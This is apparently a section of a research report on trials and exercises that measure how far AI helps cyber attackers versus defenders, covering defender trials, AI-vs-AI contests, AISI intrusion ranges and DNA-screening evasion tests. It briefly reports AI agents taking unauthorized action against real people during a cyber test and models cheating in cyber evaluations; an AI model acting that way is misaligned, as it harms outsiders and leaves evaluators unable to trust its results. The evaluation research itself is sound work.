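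METR proposes running a large trial about every six months and quicker automated tests in between. Each trial would check whether the automated tests still predict what people can do. Once researchers have recruited the participants, testing another model costs little. The plan depends on being able to restrict or withdraw a model after release. A company that controls access to its model can strengthen the safeguards if a trial reveals a danger, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

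## Trials that measure how much AI helps defenders, and how to pair them with attacker trials

A defender uplift trial has the same basic design as an attacker trial, but the participants do defensive work. Recruitment is easier because real security analysts will take part, and researchers don't need to substitute a harmless task for the real one. Scoring is harder because a defender succeeds when an attack doesn't get through, which is less visible than an attacker breaking into a test network. Most trials therefore measure something more convenient, such as speed.

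Most of the randomized evidence on defenders comes from Microsoft's tests of its own security products. This is a reason to examine more than the headline figures, although the company's researchers also published unfavorable results.

### Analysts and administrators

Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper*, gave an AI assistant to half of a group of 147 security professionals. Participants investigated a simulated ransomware attack and a simulated email fraud, answered multiple-choice questions and wrote a summary. Those with AI scored 9.74 out of 15 on the questions, compared with 9.07 for the control group, and worked 23 percent faster after an adjustment for accuracy.

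The gains were uneven. Summaries by AI users contained about 50 percent more of the key facts, but participants could paste in the assistant's own summary, and the automated grader had no instruction to check for invented claims. On questions about how to respond to the attack, professionals with AI were no more accurate and took 26 percent longer. The whitepaper suggests that the assistant's loading time, often more than 20 seconds, slowed them down on an already short task. Response is the stage at which a defender stops an intruder, so it matters more to the balance between attackers and defenders than summary writing does.

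In a parallel trial with 149 novices, AI users answered 35 percent more questions correctly overall and did 43 percent better on response. As with attackers, the least skilled people seem to gain most. Edelman and colleagues expect smaller gains in real work, because their tasks closely matched what the assistant could do. The novices with AI estimated that it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the control group took only 5 minutes longer than they did, partly because many of its members gave up. Surveys that ask security teams how much AI helps them could be just as inaccurate. The trials ended in January 2024, so their exact figures describe AI that is long out of date.

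In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an AI agent that sorts suspicious emails. Microsoft employees had reported the emails, and 167 outside analysts each judged 25 of them as malicious or harmless. The control group saw them in random order. A second group started with the emails the agent suspected and also saw its verdicts and reasons. A third group got the same order but did not know that an AI had chosen it.

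Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes that the agent closes every email it classifies as harmless without an analyst seeing it, which is how the product works. About 83 percent of the gain came from analysts having fewer emails to review, and the rest came from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

For the offense-defense balance, the share of malicious emails that analysts caught is more useful than the number they caught per minute. The agent made no mistakes on the original sample, which contained only 11 malicious emails, and analysts working with it caught 88 percent of them, against 79 percent for the control group. Bono also calculated results for an agent that wrongly clears a fifth of malicious emails, which is close to what Microsoft measured on larger samples. With that agent, analysts would find about five times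 as many malicious emails per minute as the control group but catch only 70 percent of the total. The difference from the control group's 79 percent is not statistically significant. The same trial can therefore be reported as a fivefold gain in productivity or as no improvement in stopping attacks, depending on the endpoint.

AI also seems to help with preventive work. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, asked 162 administrators to improve the rules that decide who can log in to a company's systems. Those with a specialized agent were 48 percent more accurate and needed 43 percent less time to reach the same accuracy. They gained most at spotting missing protections, where the average score rose from 0.15 to 0.46 out of 1, which still leaves many gaps open. The control group could use any other AI tool, so the trial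 measured what this agent adds for people who already have AI. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial compared AI with no AI, so the two results have different baselines.

Evidence from working security teams is less controlled. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organizations that adopted Microsoft's assistant with 88 similar ones that did not, using more than 95,000 security incidents. There was no clear effect in the first two months after adoption, but in the third month adopters closed incidents about 30 percent faster relative to the others. The organizations chose whether to adopt, and one that buys an AI tool may have just received a bigger budget and hired more analysts. The main analysis also left out incidents that took more than 12 hours to close, which probably include many of the serious ones. If the two-month delay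 is real, a trial lasting an afternoon may miss gains that come only after a team has reorganized its work around the tool.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) followed analysts in a working security operations center, the team that watches an organization's network. The analysts chose which alerts to take to the AI, and the researchers changed the AI's instructions and model during the study. This design is good for learning how people use such a tool, but it gives no estimate of uplift.

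Studies of AI code review often test the tool alone, without a human reviewer. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, ran an AI reviewer on code with known security flaws and found that it often missed critical ones while commenting on style and spelling. To measure uplift, they would have needed to compare human reviewers working with and without the tool. The result also soon became outdated, because within a year newer models were finding serious flaws in code that people had already checked.

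### The UK government's 407 findings

In 2026 the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran weekly hackathons in which teams used frontier AI models to search for flaws in government code that anyone can read online. The centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings across nine organizations in a month. Model fees came to £13,000, or about £32 per finding, excluding salaries. One flaw let an outsider post a specially structured comment to run commands on a server used to build a government service. The departments fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

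These results are impressive, but the count of 407 findings doesn't measure uplift, because no comparable teams searched the same code without AI. People who set aside time every week to hunt for flaws will find some with almost any tool. If these teams would have found 350 with ordinary scanners, AI increased the total by 16 percent, but if they would have found only 40, AI increased it about tenfold. One team gave its models a list of leads from ordinary scanners, so part of its results was due to the scanners. Departments also already knew about some of the problems and had protected against them in other ways.

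There is good reason to think AI helped, because the code had gone through extensive checks before publication and any serious flaw still unknown had survived them. But nobody can tell from this how much it helped.

A controlled version would not be much harder to run. The organizers could randomly divide the code between teams with AI and teams with only ordinary tools, give every team the same number of hours, and have experts check the findings without knowing which teams had AI. The endpoint could be the number of serious flaws confirmed and repaired within 30 days. Teams would have to stop sharing methods, as they did every week in the real exercise, because sharing would make the difference between the groups harder to see. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of randomization with such spillovers in mind. Here that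 would mean assigning whole departments, since colleagues who sit together will talk about their methods.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a similar two-week exercise, in which the institute searched its own cloud systems for unsafe settings.

### The missing trial in biology

No published trial appears to have tested whether AI helps people detect or contain a biological attack. Researchers have run randomized trials of AI in medical diagnosis, but those concern ordinary patients. A doctor who gets better at diagnosing common illnesses won't necessarily recognize the first case of a deliberate outbreak.

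Researchers could run such a trial by adding a simulated outbreak to real records of clinic visits, giving AI to half of a group of epidemiologists, and counting the days until each raises the alarm, along with any false alarms. This would measure only detection, and containing an outbreak also takes tests, vaccines and public cooperation. For now, the laboratory trial of novices has no matching defender trial, so the controlled evidence in biology covers only how much AI helps attackers.

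### Why defense is harder to score

The most relevant outcome for a defender is the number of successful attacks, but serious attacks on any one organization are rare. Suppose 5 percent of hospitals suffer a serious breach each year, and AI cuts this to 2.5 percent. By the same calculation as for the laboratory trial, a study would need to follow about 710 hospitals in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

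Even a study that large could give misleading results. A hospital with better detection will discover intrusions that it would once have missed, so it may record more breaches. Criminals may also attack the control group instead of the protected hospitals, in which case the difference between the groups would exaggerate how much AI reduces crime overall.

Trials with simulated attacks avoid these problems but need a second outcome measure. A defender can stop every attack on a network by switching it off, so researchers also have to check that the systems still work. A trial that counted only blocked intrusions would miss the kind of damage caused in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers worldwide.

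Defenders also have to confirm each flaw they find, write and test a repair, and install it on every affected machine. Suppose a team finds ten flaws a week and can repair five. If AI lets it find 100, the team still repairs only five, though it may choose them better. In the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's own exercise, AI produced possible findings far faster than people could check them. The LessWrong essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits* notes that many organizations already have backlogs of tens of thousands of unrepaired flaws.

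A repair can help attackers for a while, because they can study the published update to learn what the flaw was and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. For a hospital that takes three months to update, a flaw that defenders found and fixed may be more dangerous than one nobody knew about. Trials should therefore measure how many machines are still vulnerable or, better, how many attacks on them succeed.

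### Whether defenders can use AI as freely as attackers

Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026 that AI helps attackers more than defenders because the two sides do different kinds of work. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political.

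An AI agent attacking a system can tell when it has got in, and it can keep trying until it does. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, explains why Chismon thinks defenders can't work this way. Defensive work often has no clear point at which an automated system can tell it has succeeded. It also takes place on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can stop a business just as an attack can. A failed attempt usually does an attacker little harm, but a defender's mistake can do so much damage that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

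Many of the obstacles defenders face are non-technical. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, cites examples from the NCSC, including getting money to replace an old server, finding a time to install updates and getting approval for a firewall change. An AI agent can write the request, but somebody still has to approve it.

If Chismon is right, the Microsoft trials overstate what defenders will gain in practice. Participants worked in simulated systems or on copies of old emails, where they didn't need permission and their mistakes couldn't shut down a business. The paper on the login-rules trial lists organizational norms, compliance and integration costs among the obstacles the trial left out. Attacker trials also leave out obstacles, such as the risk of arrest, but criminal gangs can try a new tool without formal approval.

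Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a Firefox release in April 2026 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had helped find. An earlier model had led to 22 such fixes. Mozilla argues that attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months of expert labor on finding one flaw, while defenders had to find them all. That advantage shrinks if AI makes every flaw easy to find. Mozilla also argues that the number of flaws is limited, so defenders can eventually fix them all.

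Mozilla's work also avoids several of Chismon's obstacles. Its developers can test a repair before releasing it, a crash that no longer happens is a clear sign of success, and one company can approve the repair and send it to users. Like the UK exercise, this was not a trial, and Mozilla worked with the company that makes the model. But Mozilla counted repairs it had shipped, which is closer to a useful endpoint than a count of findings.

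*Vulnerabilities and exploits* argues more generally that AI lets defenders search nearly all of a program instead of a small part, leaving few flaws for attackers. This is in line with Garfinkel and Dafoe's result that heavy investment eventually favors defense. The essay's guess is that Mythos Preview and earlier methods found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the programs they examined. However, it predicts that 2026 and 2027 will be difficult because updates spread slowly, and that AI will favor attackers for much longer in live intrusions, where an agent moves through a company's network. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agrees with Mozilla, provided that defenders can write repairs and get them to users quickly.

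Both sides are largely right, but about different defenders. Mozilla's reply works for companies that write their own software and can update it remotely, while Chismon's argument applies to a hospital or water utility that runs other companies' software on machines it is afraid to restart. Neither argument includes a measurement of how large the effects are. In late September, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, without a comparable rise in attacks. This is some evidence against the more pessimistic forecasts, but three months is a short time, and victims often discover breaches late or never report them.

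### Comparing both sides on one outcome

To compare an attacker trial with a defender trial, researchers have to express AI's effect in each as a change in the probability that an attack gets through.

Let *a* be the probability that an attacker produces an attack that would work if nobody stopped it, and let *d* be the probability that the defender stops such an attack. The probability that an attack gets through is

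S = a(1 − d)

Suppose AI raises *a* from 0.30 to 0.45 and *d* from 0.50 to 0.60. Without AI, S is 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. With AI on both sides, it is 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18. Attacks succeed 1.2 times as often, so the balance has shifted toward offense.

Now suppose the defender starts out much stronger, and AI raises *d* from 0.90 to 0.95. S falls by a quarter, from 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 to 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225. The balance shifts toward defense even though the defender gained only 5 percentage points, compared with 10 in the first example, because S depends on the share of attacks that the defender fails to stop. Raising *d* from 0.90 to 0.95 cuts that share in half, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.60 cuts it by a fifth.

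Writing the change as a ratio makes this easier to see:

S with AI ÷ S without AI = (a with AI ÷ a without AI) × (1 − d with AI) ÷ (1 − d without AI)

The first example gives 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, and the second gives 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. In each product, the first factor is the risk ratio from an attacker trial and the second is the risk ratio for the defender's failures, so defender trials should report how many attacks people missed as well as how many they caught. When AI makes attackers 1.5 times as successful, defenders have to cut their failures by a third to keep S unchanged. A defender who stops half of all attacks would need to stop 67 percent, and one who stops 90 percent would need to stop 93 percent.

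The result also gives the change in the cost ratio Y/X. If each attempt costs an attacker $1,000, the expected cost of one success in the first example falls from about $6,700 to about $5,600. If the defender's spending stays the same, Y/X falls by about 17 percent. The formula covers only a single attempt. If AI also doubles the number of attempts, there will be 2.4 times as many successful attacks each year.

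Each trial's uncertainty also carries into the combined result. The laboratory trial's risk ratio had a 95 percent range from 0.24 to 2.62. Suppose a matching defender trial showed, with no uncertainty, that AI halves the defender's failures. The combined range would run from 0.12 to 1.31. Because that range includes 1, the two trials together could not show which side had gained.

Existing trials can't supply the two factors because they measured different things. RAND's participants broke into test machines, while Microsoft's analysts sorted emails and answered questions about incidents. In a proper pair, the defenders have to face the same kind of attack that the attackers produce, and *d* has to be measured on attacks that would otherwise have worked, so catching a phishing email that no employee would have fallen for shouldn't count.

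Both trials also need AI of the same generation, the same kind of control group and similar ways of using AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people, mostly undergraduates, who used an AI assistant in a 24-hour hacking contest. Participants' poor instructions often limited the AI more than its own reasoning did. The best autonomous agent, given the same challenges, scored high enough to come second and cost less than $100 to run. If attackers used autonomous agents and defenders used a chat assistant, comparing their results would mostly measure the difference between the two kinds of tool.

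### The four-cell design

Multiplying results from two separate trials is valid only if AI helps the defender equally against attacks made with and without AI. To check this, researchers can randomly assign AI on both sides, which creates four combinations. The table uses the numbers from the first example.

| Probability that an attack gets through | Defender without AI | Defender with AI |
|---|---|---|
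| **Attacker without AI** | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| **Attacker with AI** | 0.225 | 0.18, if the effects simply multiply |

Two separate trials can estimate every cell except the last, which describes a world where both sides have AI. The interaction term measures how far the true value of that cell is from the prediction:

Interaction = (S both × S neither) ÷ (S attacker only × S defender only)

If the effects simply multiply, the interaction equals 1 and 18 percent of attacks in the last cell get through. If 27 percent get through, the interaction is 1.5, and defenders with AI stop only 40 percent of AI-made attacks, fewer than the 50 percent they would stop without it. If 9 percent get through, the interaction is 0.5 and defenders with AI stop 80 percent. Two separate trials would have predicted 18 percent in either of these last two cases.

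Bono's phishing trial shows how the interaction could rise above 1. With the product's normal settings, analysts catch 88 percent of the malicious emails that the agent passes on to them and none of those it wrongly clears. If the agent wrongly clears a tenth of malicious emails, the team catches about 79 percent, the same as analysts working by hand. If attackers used AI to write emails that the agent wrongly cleared half the time, the team would catch only 44 percent, while analysts without the agent might still catch 79 percent if the new emails were no more convincing to people. Having analysts read every email would only partly help, because in the trial those who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46 percent of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17 percent in the control group.

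The interaction could also fall below 1. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* suggests that attackers and defenders who search the same code with the same model would probably find many of the same flaws. The attacker's AI would then mostly find flaws that had already been fixed because the defender's AI found them first.

Researchers need to say which scale they use to measure the interaction. Many statistical programs add and subtract probabilities by default. On that scale, the table has an interaction of 0.18 − 0.225 − 0.12 + 0.15 = −0.015, even though the effects multiply exactly. A reader could mistake this for evidence that the defender's AI works especially well against AI-made attacks.

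The main practical difficulty is sample size. With 100 independent attacks per cell and the probabilities in the table, the 95 percent range for an interaction of 1 would run from about 0.4 to 2.5, too wide to distinguish any of the cases above. With 1,000 per cell, it would narrow to about 0.75 to 1.33. Attacks by the same person are not independent, so the number of people matters too. AI agents could produce thousands of attempts cheaply, but the three cells in which at least one side works without AI still need people.

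No published study appears to have run all four cells with human participants, random assignment on both sides and a single endpoint. Contests between AI agents can provide data for the cell where both sides have AI, but they can't measure how much either side gained over people working without it.

Phishing would be the easiest attack to study first. Volunteers could write emails to a fictional company, half of them with AI, and a test on ordinary readers would show which emails work. Analysts with and without AI would then sort a mixture of those emails and harmless messages. The study would need no live network, and the emails would never reach a real victim. Its main weakness is that the attackers would finish before the defenders began, so the attackers could not see which emails were caught and try something else.

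## Live exercises between attackers and defenders

In a live exercise, a red team attacks a system while a blue team defends it. The attackers can see what the defenders have blocked and try something else, and the defenders can adapt in turn.

Many tests that look like exercises have no blue team. An AI agent attacks a network that somebody configured and then left alone. The network may still be hard to break into if it has strict access controls and software that blocks suspicious programs, but nobody investigates alerts, changes stolen passwords or disconnects infected machines. Such a test measures *a*, the probability that an attack works if nobody steps in. To measure *d*, the probability that a defender stops the attack, researchers need a defender who reacts.

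### How an exercise runs

Most organizers first build a cyber range that imitates a company's network, sometimes with simulated employees who generate ordinary traffic. Organizers also have to seal the range off from the outside world. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

The organizers then choose what access each side starts with. An attacker may start outside the network with only an address, or inside it with an employee's account, as if a phishing email had already worked. The further inside the attacker starts, the more of the attack the exercise leaves out. Defenders usually start with full control of their own machines.

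The rules of an exercise may forbid attackers from crashing the network, and they need to stop defenders from winning by unplugging it. A time limit can favor defenders, because an intrusion takes many steps while a defender may make a useful repair in the first few minutes.

Attackers are fairly easy to score because they either reach the target or don't. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which tested an AI defender on two ranges that included industrial equipment, scores the defender by combining three measures: how far the attacker gets, how much the organization's work suffers, and how much damage the defender's own actions cause. It measures these throughout the exercise, whereas a score taken only at the end could be the same for a defender who removed an intruder in ten minutes and one who took ten hours.

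The weight given to each measure can determine who wins. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared automated defenders over 134 simulated attacks. The top-ranked defender came first largely because it intervened more cautiously than its rivals and so received smaller penalties for its defensive actions. A more aggressive defender might have won if the organizers had penalized each intervention less.

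Results also depend on what each side knows. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) ran automated defenders through simulated attacks, first with perfectly accurate alerts and then with a 1 percent rate of false alarms and missed signals. With perfect alerts, two of the defenders did well by almost instantly disabling the machine where the attacker had started. The errors lowered scores significantly, and a defender designed for unreliable alerts rose from last to first among the three active defenders. Human defenders in an announced exercise have an advantage similar to perfect alerts because they know an attack is coming, whereas a hospital's security team may wait years for a serious one.

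### Twenty-three contests between AI agents

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) set AI agents against each other in attack/defense capture-the-flag contests. In each contest, two teams had identical vulnerable machines, and each team had one agent to attack the opponent's machine and another to defend its own. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. The attacking agent received only the address of its target, while the defending agent received the administrator's password for the machine it protected. The agents had 15 minutes. A team could earn up to 300 points for capturing flags and up to 200 for keeping its own services running.

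The 23 contests produced 46 team results. Attackers got into the opposing machine 13 times (28.3 percent), and defenders repaired at least one flaw 25 times (54.3 percent). The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.019). Judged by these rates alone, AI would appear to be much better at defense.

But many of the defending agents broke something, often by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. Only 11 (23.9 percent) repaired a flaw and kept their services fully available, and only 7 of those (15.2 percent of all defenders) also kept the opponent out. Neither rate differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3 percent.

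The study's match-by-match results make it possible to calculate two more versions of defensive success, which the table includes.

| What counts as a successful defense | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody broke in | 33 | 71.7% |
| Repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Nobody broke in, and services stayed fully available | 18 | 39.1% |
| Repaired a flaw, and services stayed fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
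| Repaired a flaw, services stayed fully available, and nobody broke in | 7 | 15.2% |

The defenders' success rate can therefore be more than twice the attack rate of 28.3 percent, or about half of it, for the same contest events.

The share of defenders who repaired something, 54.3 percent, is a poor measure of how safe the machines were. Opponents got into 8 of the 25 machines whose defenders had repaired something, and into 5 of the 21 whose defenders had repaired nothing. Repairs could still be useful, because machines with obvious flaws probably gave both agents something to find. A defender could also fix one flaw while the attacker used another, or fix the right one too late.

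The strictest definition requires a repair, so it counts 11 teams as failures even though nobody broke in and their services never went down. Dropping that requirement raises the defenders' success rate to 39.1 percent. The resulting definition is closest to what an organization wants from its defenders, but it also gives them credit when attackers are incompetent. In 6 of the 23 contests, neither team repaired a flaw or broke into anything. The contest platform didn't disclose which flaws each machine had, and in a few cases the researchers couldn't tell whether an attacker had failed because of a good defense or had missed the way in.

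### What a small, short contest can show

The data are too limited to support Balassone and colleagues' description of near parity under the two stricter definitions. When defenders had to repair a flaw and keep services available, attackers led by 4 percentage points, with a 95 percent range from 14 points behind to 22 points ahead. When defenders also had to keep everyone out, attackers led by 13 points, with a range from 4 points behind to 30 ahead. The results are therefore consistent with a 30-point lead, which would be a large advantage for offense.

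The true ranges are probably wider still, because the statistical tests treat the 46 teams as independent. The paper calls this choice conservative, but the two teams in each contest defended identical machines, and three machine types came up twice. If a machine has an obvious flaw, both teams are likely to find it, so the 46 results contain less information than 46 unrelated ones would.

The 15-minute limit also affected the results. Attackers captured a first flag only 6 times and took full control of a machine only once. Twelve contests ended in draws. In 10 of the 11 that had a winner, both teams had the same number of attack points, so the team that kept its services running better won. With several hours, more attackers would presumably have completed their attacks, but defenders would also have had time to notice and undo their own mistakes, so it isn't obvious which side would have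 gained more. Real defenders can also prepare before an attack, but these agents first saw their machines when the attack began.

People had to redirect agents that strayed from their task during the contests, but newer models need much less of this help. Nobody can repeat the study on the same platform, because its operator, Hack The Box, closed it in June 2025. Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software, took part in the research, and the paper ends with a call for defenders to adopt that software.

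Every team had AI for both attack and defense, so the contests fill only one cell of the four-cell design and can't show how far AI has shifted the balance. People also tend to leave out the conditions when they repeat what the contests found about which side was ahead. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, reports that the contests found no significant difference between attack and defense, without mentioning the definition under which defense was clearly ahead.

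### The AI Security Institute's passive ranges

AISI has tested far more capable models over much longer attacks, but without opponents. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. AISI reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

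Within weeks, that range was becoming less useful as a test. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, in 3 of 10. AISI noted that its ranges at the time had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. RAND's retest of its own challenges with agents also had no active defenders.

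AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. The designers had planted a weak path in each earlier range but not in this one. The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and were told only to gain administrative control of the research section.

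AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra. The median time was 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a cost of $168, and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

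Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 percent. Even that rate is very high, and the larger uncertainty is how often the model would succeed on other networks. The twelve runs measure only how reliably it can break into one network. To estimate how often it would break into companies' networks in general, researchers would have to test it on many different ones.

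### How the test conditions affect the result

AISI turned the models' safeguards off, so the result applies only to attackers whom safeguards don't stop. The number of such attackers may grow. In 2026 AISI found that freely downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra during 2027. But AISI cautioned that its comparison doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the sudden improvements that began with Mythos Preview.

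The range also had no security team and no human or AI incident response, as Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes. An intruder could work for 15 hours, or 42, without anyone looking into what it was doing. To see how much this could matter, suppose that a security team has a 5 percent chance each hour of noticing the intruder and removing it for good. The chance that an attack lasting *t* hours gets through is then

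0.95^t

If a defending team had a 5 percent chance of detecting an intruder each hour, an attack lasting 15.4 hours would have about a 45 percent chance of going undetected, and one lasting 42.6 hours about 11 percent. Two models that took these times and always succeeded against a passive network would differ by a factor of four against this defender. The 5 percent is invented, and a real team's chance would depend on how much noise the intruder made. But the calculation shows why researchers should record how long each attack takes even when every attack succeeds.

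An attacker can also survive longer by being harder to notice, but newer models may have improved less at this. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent on evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent. The score for finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85 to 100 percent. The improvement between these models on Zero Energy, from no successes to success on every attempt, could therefore be smaller on a network that people are monitoring.

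The models also started with more access than AISI had intended. A mistake in the range's router settings let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The test therefore doesn't show that they could have broken through that outer layer, and the recorded times don't include how long that would have taken. The result is still informative because real networks contain similar mistakes, but it applies to a weaker network than the one AISI designed.

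AISI had to disable one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and the range's machines lacked updates from September 2026 onward, which made the attack easier. But the network was also small and had no careless employees or forgotten old servers, which often help real intruders. It had no cloud services either, although most companies now depend on them. AISI did not measure how much better the models would do with a skilled person guiding them.

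"Hardened" has no fixed meaning across tests. GPT-6 Astra beat AISI's hardened range in every completed run, yet Irregular found that it was unable to successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two results are compatible because the targets, budgets and rules were different. But readers would get very different ideas of how safe a well-defended company is, depending on which result they saw.

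Another reason to read the logs as well as the scores is that models sometimes cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A real attacker would also take an unintended shortcut, but if the shortcut exists only because of how the test was built, the success isn't evidence of what the model could do on real networks.

### Adding a defender who reacts

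Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an AI attacker on the same networks with and without AI defenders. They tried three arrangements: one defending agent at a bottleneck in the network, one on every machine, and a single agent with full control of them all. The defenders could fix weaknesses, watch for intruders and respond during the attack.

The attacker captured every flag on two undefended networks from an open-source cyber range, one with 6 machines and one with 30. Against the most effective defense, it captured none in the 60 minutes allowed. In a military intelligence scenario, defense reduced the number of machines the attacker took over from 16 to zero. A simulated company network was harder to protect, and the defender there slowed the attacker by a factor of three and cut the number of machines lost by 45 percent, from 11 out of 13 to about 6.

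These pairs show the defender's effect more clearly than the paper's headline comparison because each pair uses the same network with and without a defender. In the headline comparison, attackers succeeded 41 to 100 percent of the time on passive ranges and 0 to 55 percent against active defenders. The 41 percent is a share of all the flags in eight scenarios, including large ones that the attacker couldn't finish even without a defender, so it partly reflects the difficulty of the networks.

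Even those comparisons combine two effects, because the defending agents both strengthened the machines and responded to the intruder. In the intelligence scenario, protections in place before the exercise also helped. A further condition could separate the two effects by having the agent strengthen the network, then removing the agent before the attack starts. If the attacker still failed, the company would have needed better settings rather than a round-the-clock defender.

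The study measured success by flags captured and machines taken over, neither of which shows whether the company could still do its work. In the 2025 contests, 14 of the 25 agents that repaired a flaw failed to keep their services fully available, and an agent with full control of every machine could do much more damage. The drop to zero is good evidence that AI defenders can stop an AI attacker, but weaker evidence that a business would want them to do it this way.

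A convenient measure such as detection speed can be misleading. On the simulated company network, a smaller model in the study detected the attacker ten times as fast as the leading model did, so a trial that scored only detection speed would have ranked it first. But it then failed to replace stolen login details and locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

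On the open-source range, however, the smaller model was as good as Claude Opus 4.6 at denying flags to the attacker, even though it had captured none when it played the attacker. This counts against the paper's argument that better AI will strengthen both sides equally and so keep such tests difficult. A model can evidently defend well even if it attacks very poorly, so progress could help one side more than the other. Some of the researchers are from Alias Robotics and others are from the company that supplied the military and corporate scenarios. Both companies benefit if active AI defenders look useful.

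Exercises with human defenders on real networks are made public less often, and those that are usually aren't designed to measure AI. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes two exercises by the US government's cybersecurity agency. The red team gained control over the central systems of both organizations. One security team had detected and contained the initial intrusion, while the other noticed nothing. A count of successful break-ins would give both defenders the same score, although Geller (2026), in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*, treats the outcomes as far apart. The exercises show that *d* can vary a great deal between defenders facing similar attackers, so a test against one blue team is a poor predictor of how another would do. Two organizations are too few to show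 how common either outcome is.

### Testing the software that screens DNA orders

Biology has few live exercises because red teams can't practice with real pathogens. One exception is a computer-based test of a single defense, the software that companies that make DNA to order use to catch requests for dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., *Science*, 2025) used AI to produce tens of thousands of altered versions of harmful proteins and checked whether four screening tools would flag them. The weakest tool missed more than three quarters.

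The researchers then worked with the tools' makers on patches. The patched tools caught an average of about 97 percent of the altered versions that computer models rated most likely to still work. Comparing this figure with the earlier one overstates the improvement for a typical tool, because the earlier figure is for the weakest tool and this one is an average.

The exercise had only one round, in which the attackers found a weakness and the defenders fixed it, so the 97 percent detection rate doesn't measure how well the tools would perform against someone who had studied the patches. The team also didn't make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. A detection rate also needs a matching false alarm rate, because software that rejected every order would catch 100 percent. A network defender's score needs a measure of uptime for the same reason.

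Still, the study found a specific gap in one defense and measured how far a repair closed it, which the novice laboratory trial could not do. It doesn't show whether AI favors attackers in biology as a whole, because screening is only one barrier, and an attacker would also have to produce, handle and spread the agent.

### From the exercise to the real world

Exercises are most useful for testing whether something is possible. One clean success on Zero Energy was enough to show that an AI agent can take over that kind of network without human help. Earlier failures could not have ruled this out, however many there were. Exercises also show how long an attack takes, and therefore how quickly a security team has to react. Researchers can learn which defenses matter by running the same attack with a particular defense on and then off. For instance, the smaller model's failure on the company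 network suggests that replacing stolen login details quickly can matter more than detecting the intruder first.

An exercise can't measure how many attacks will happen in the real world, because its agents attack when the organizers tell them to. Criminals decide whether to attack, and they choose victims by weighing the likely payment against the effort and the risk of arrest. If a new model raises an attack's success rate from 10 to 50 percent, there will be 8 more successful attacks if 20 gangs each use it once and 800 more if 2,000 gangs do, but the exercise will give the same result in both cases.

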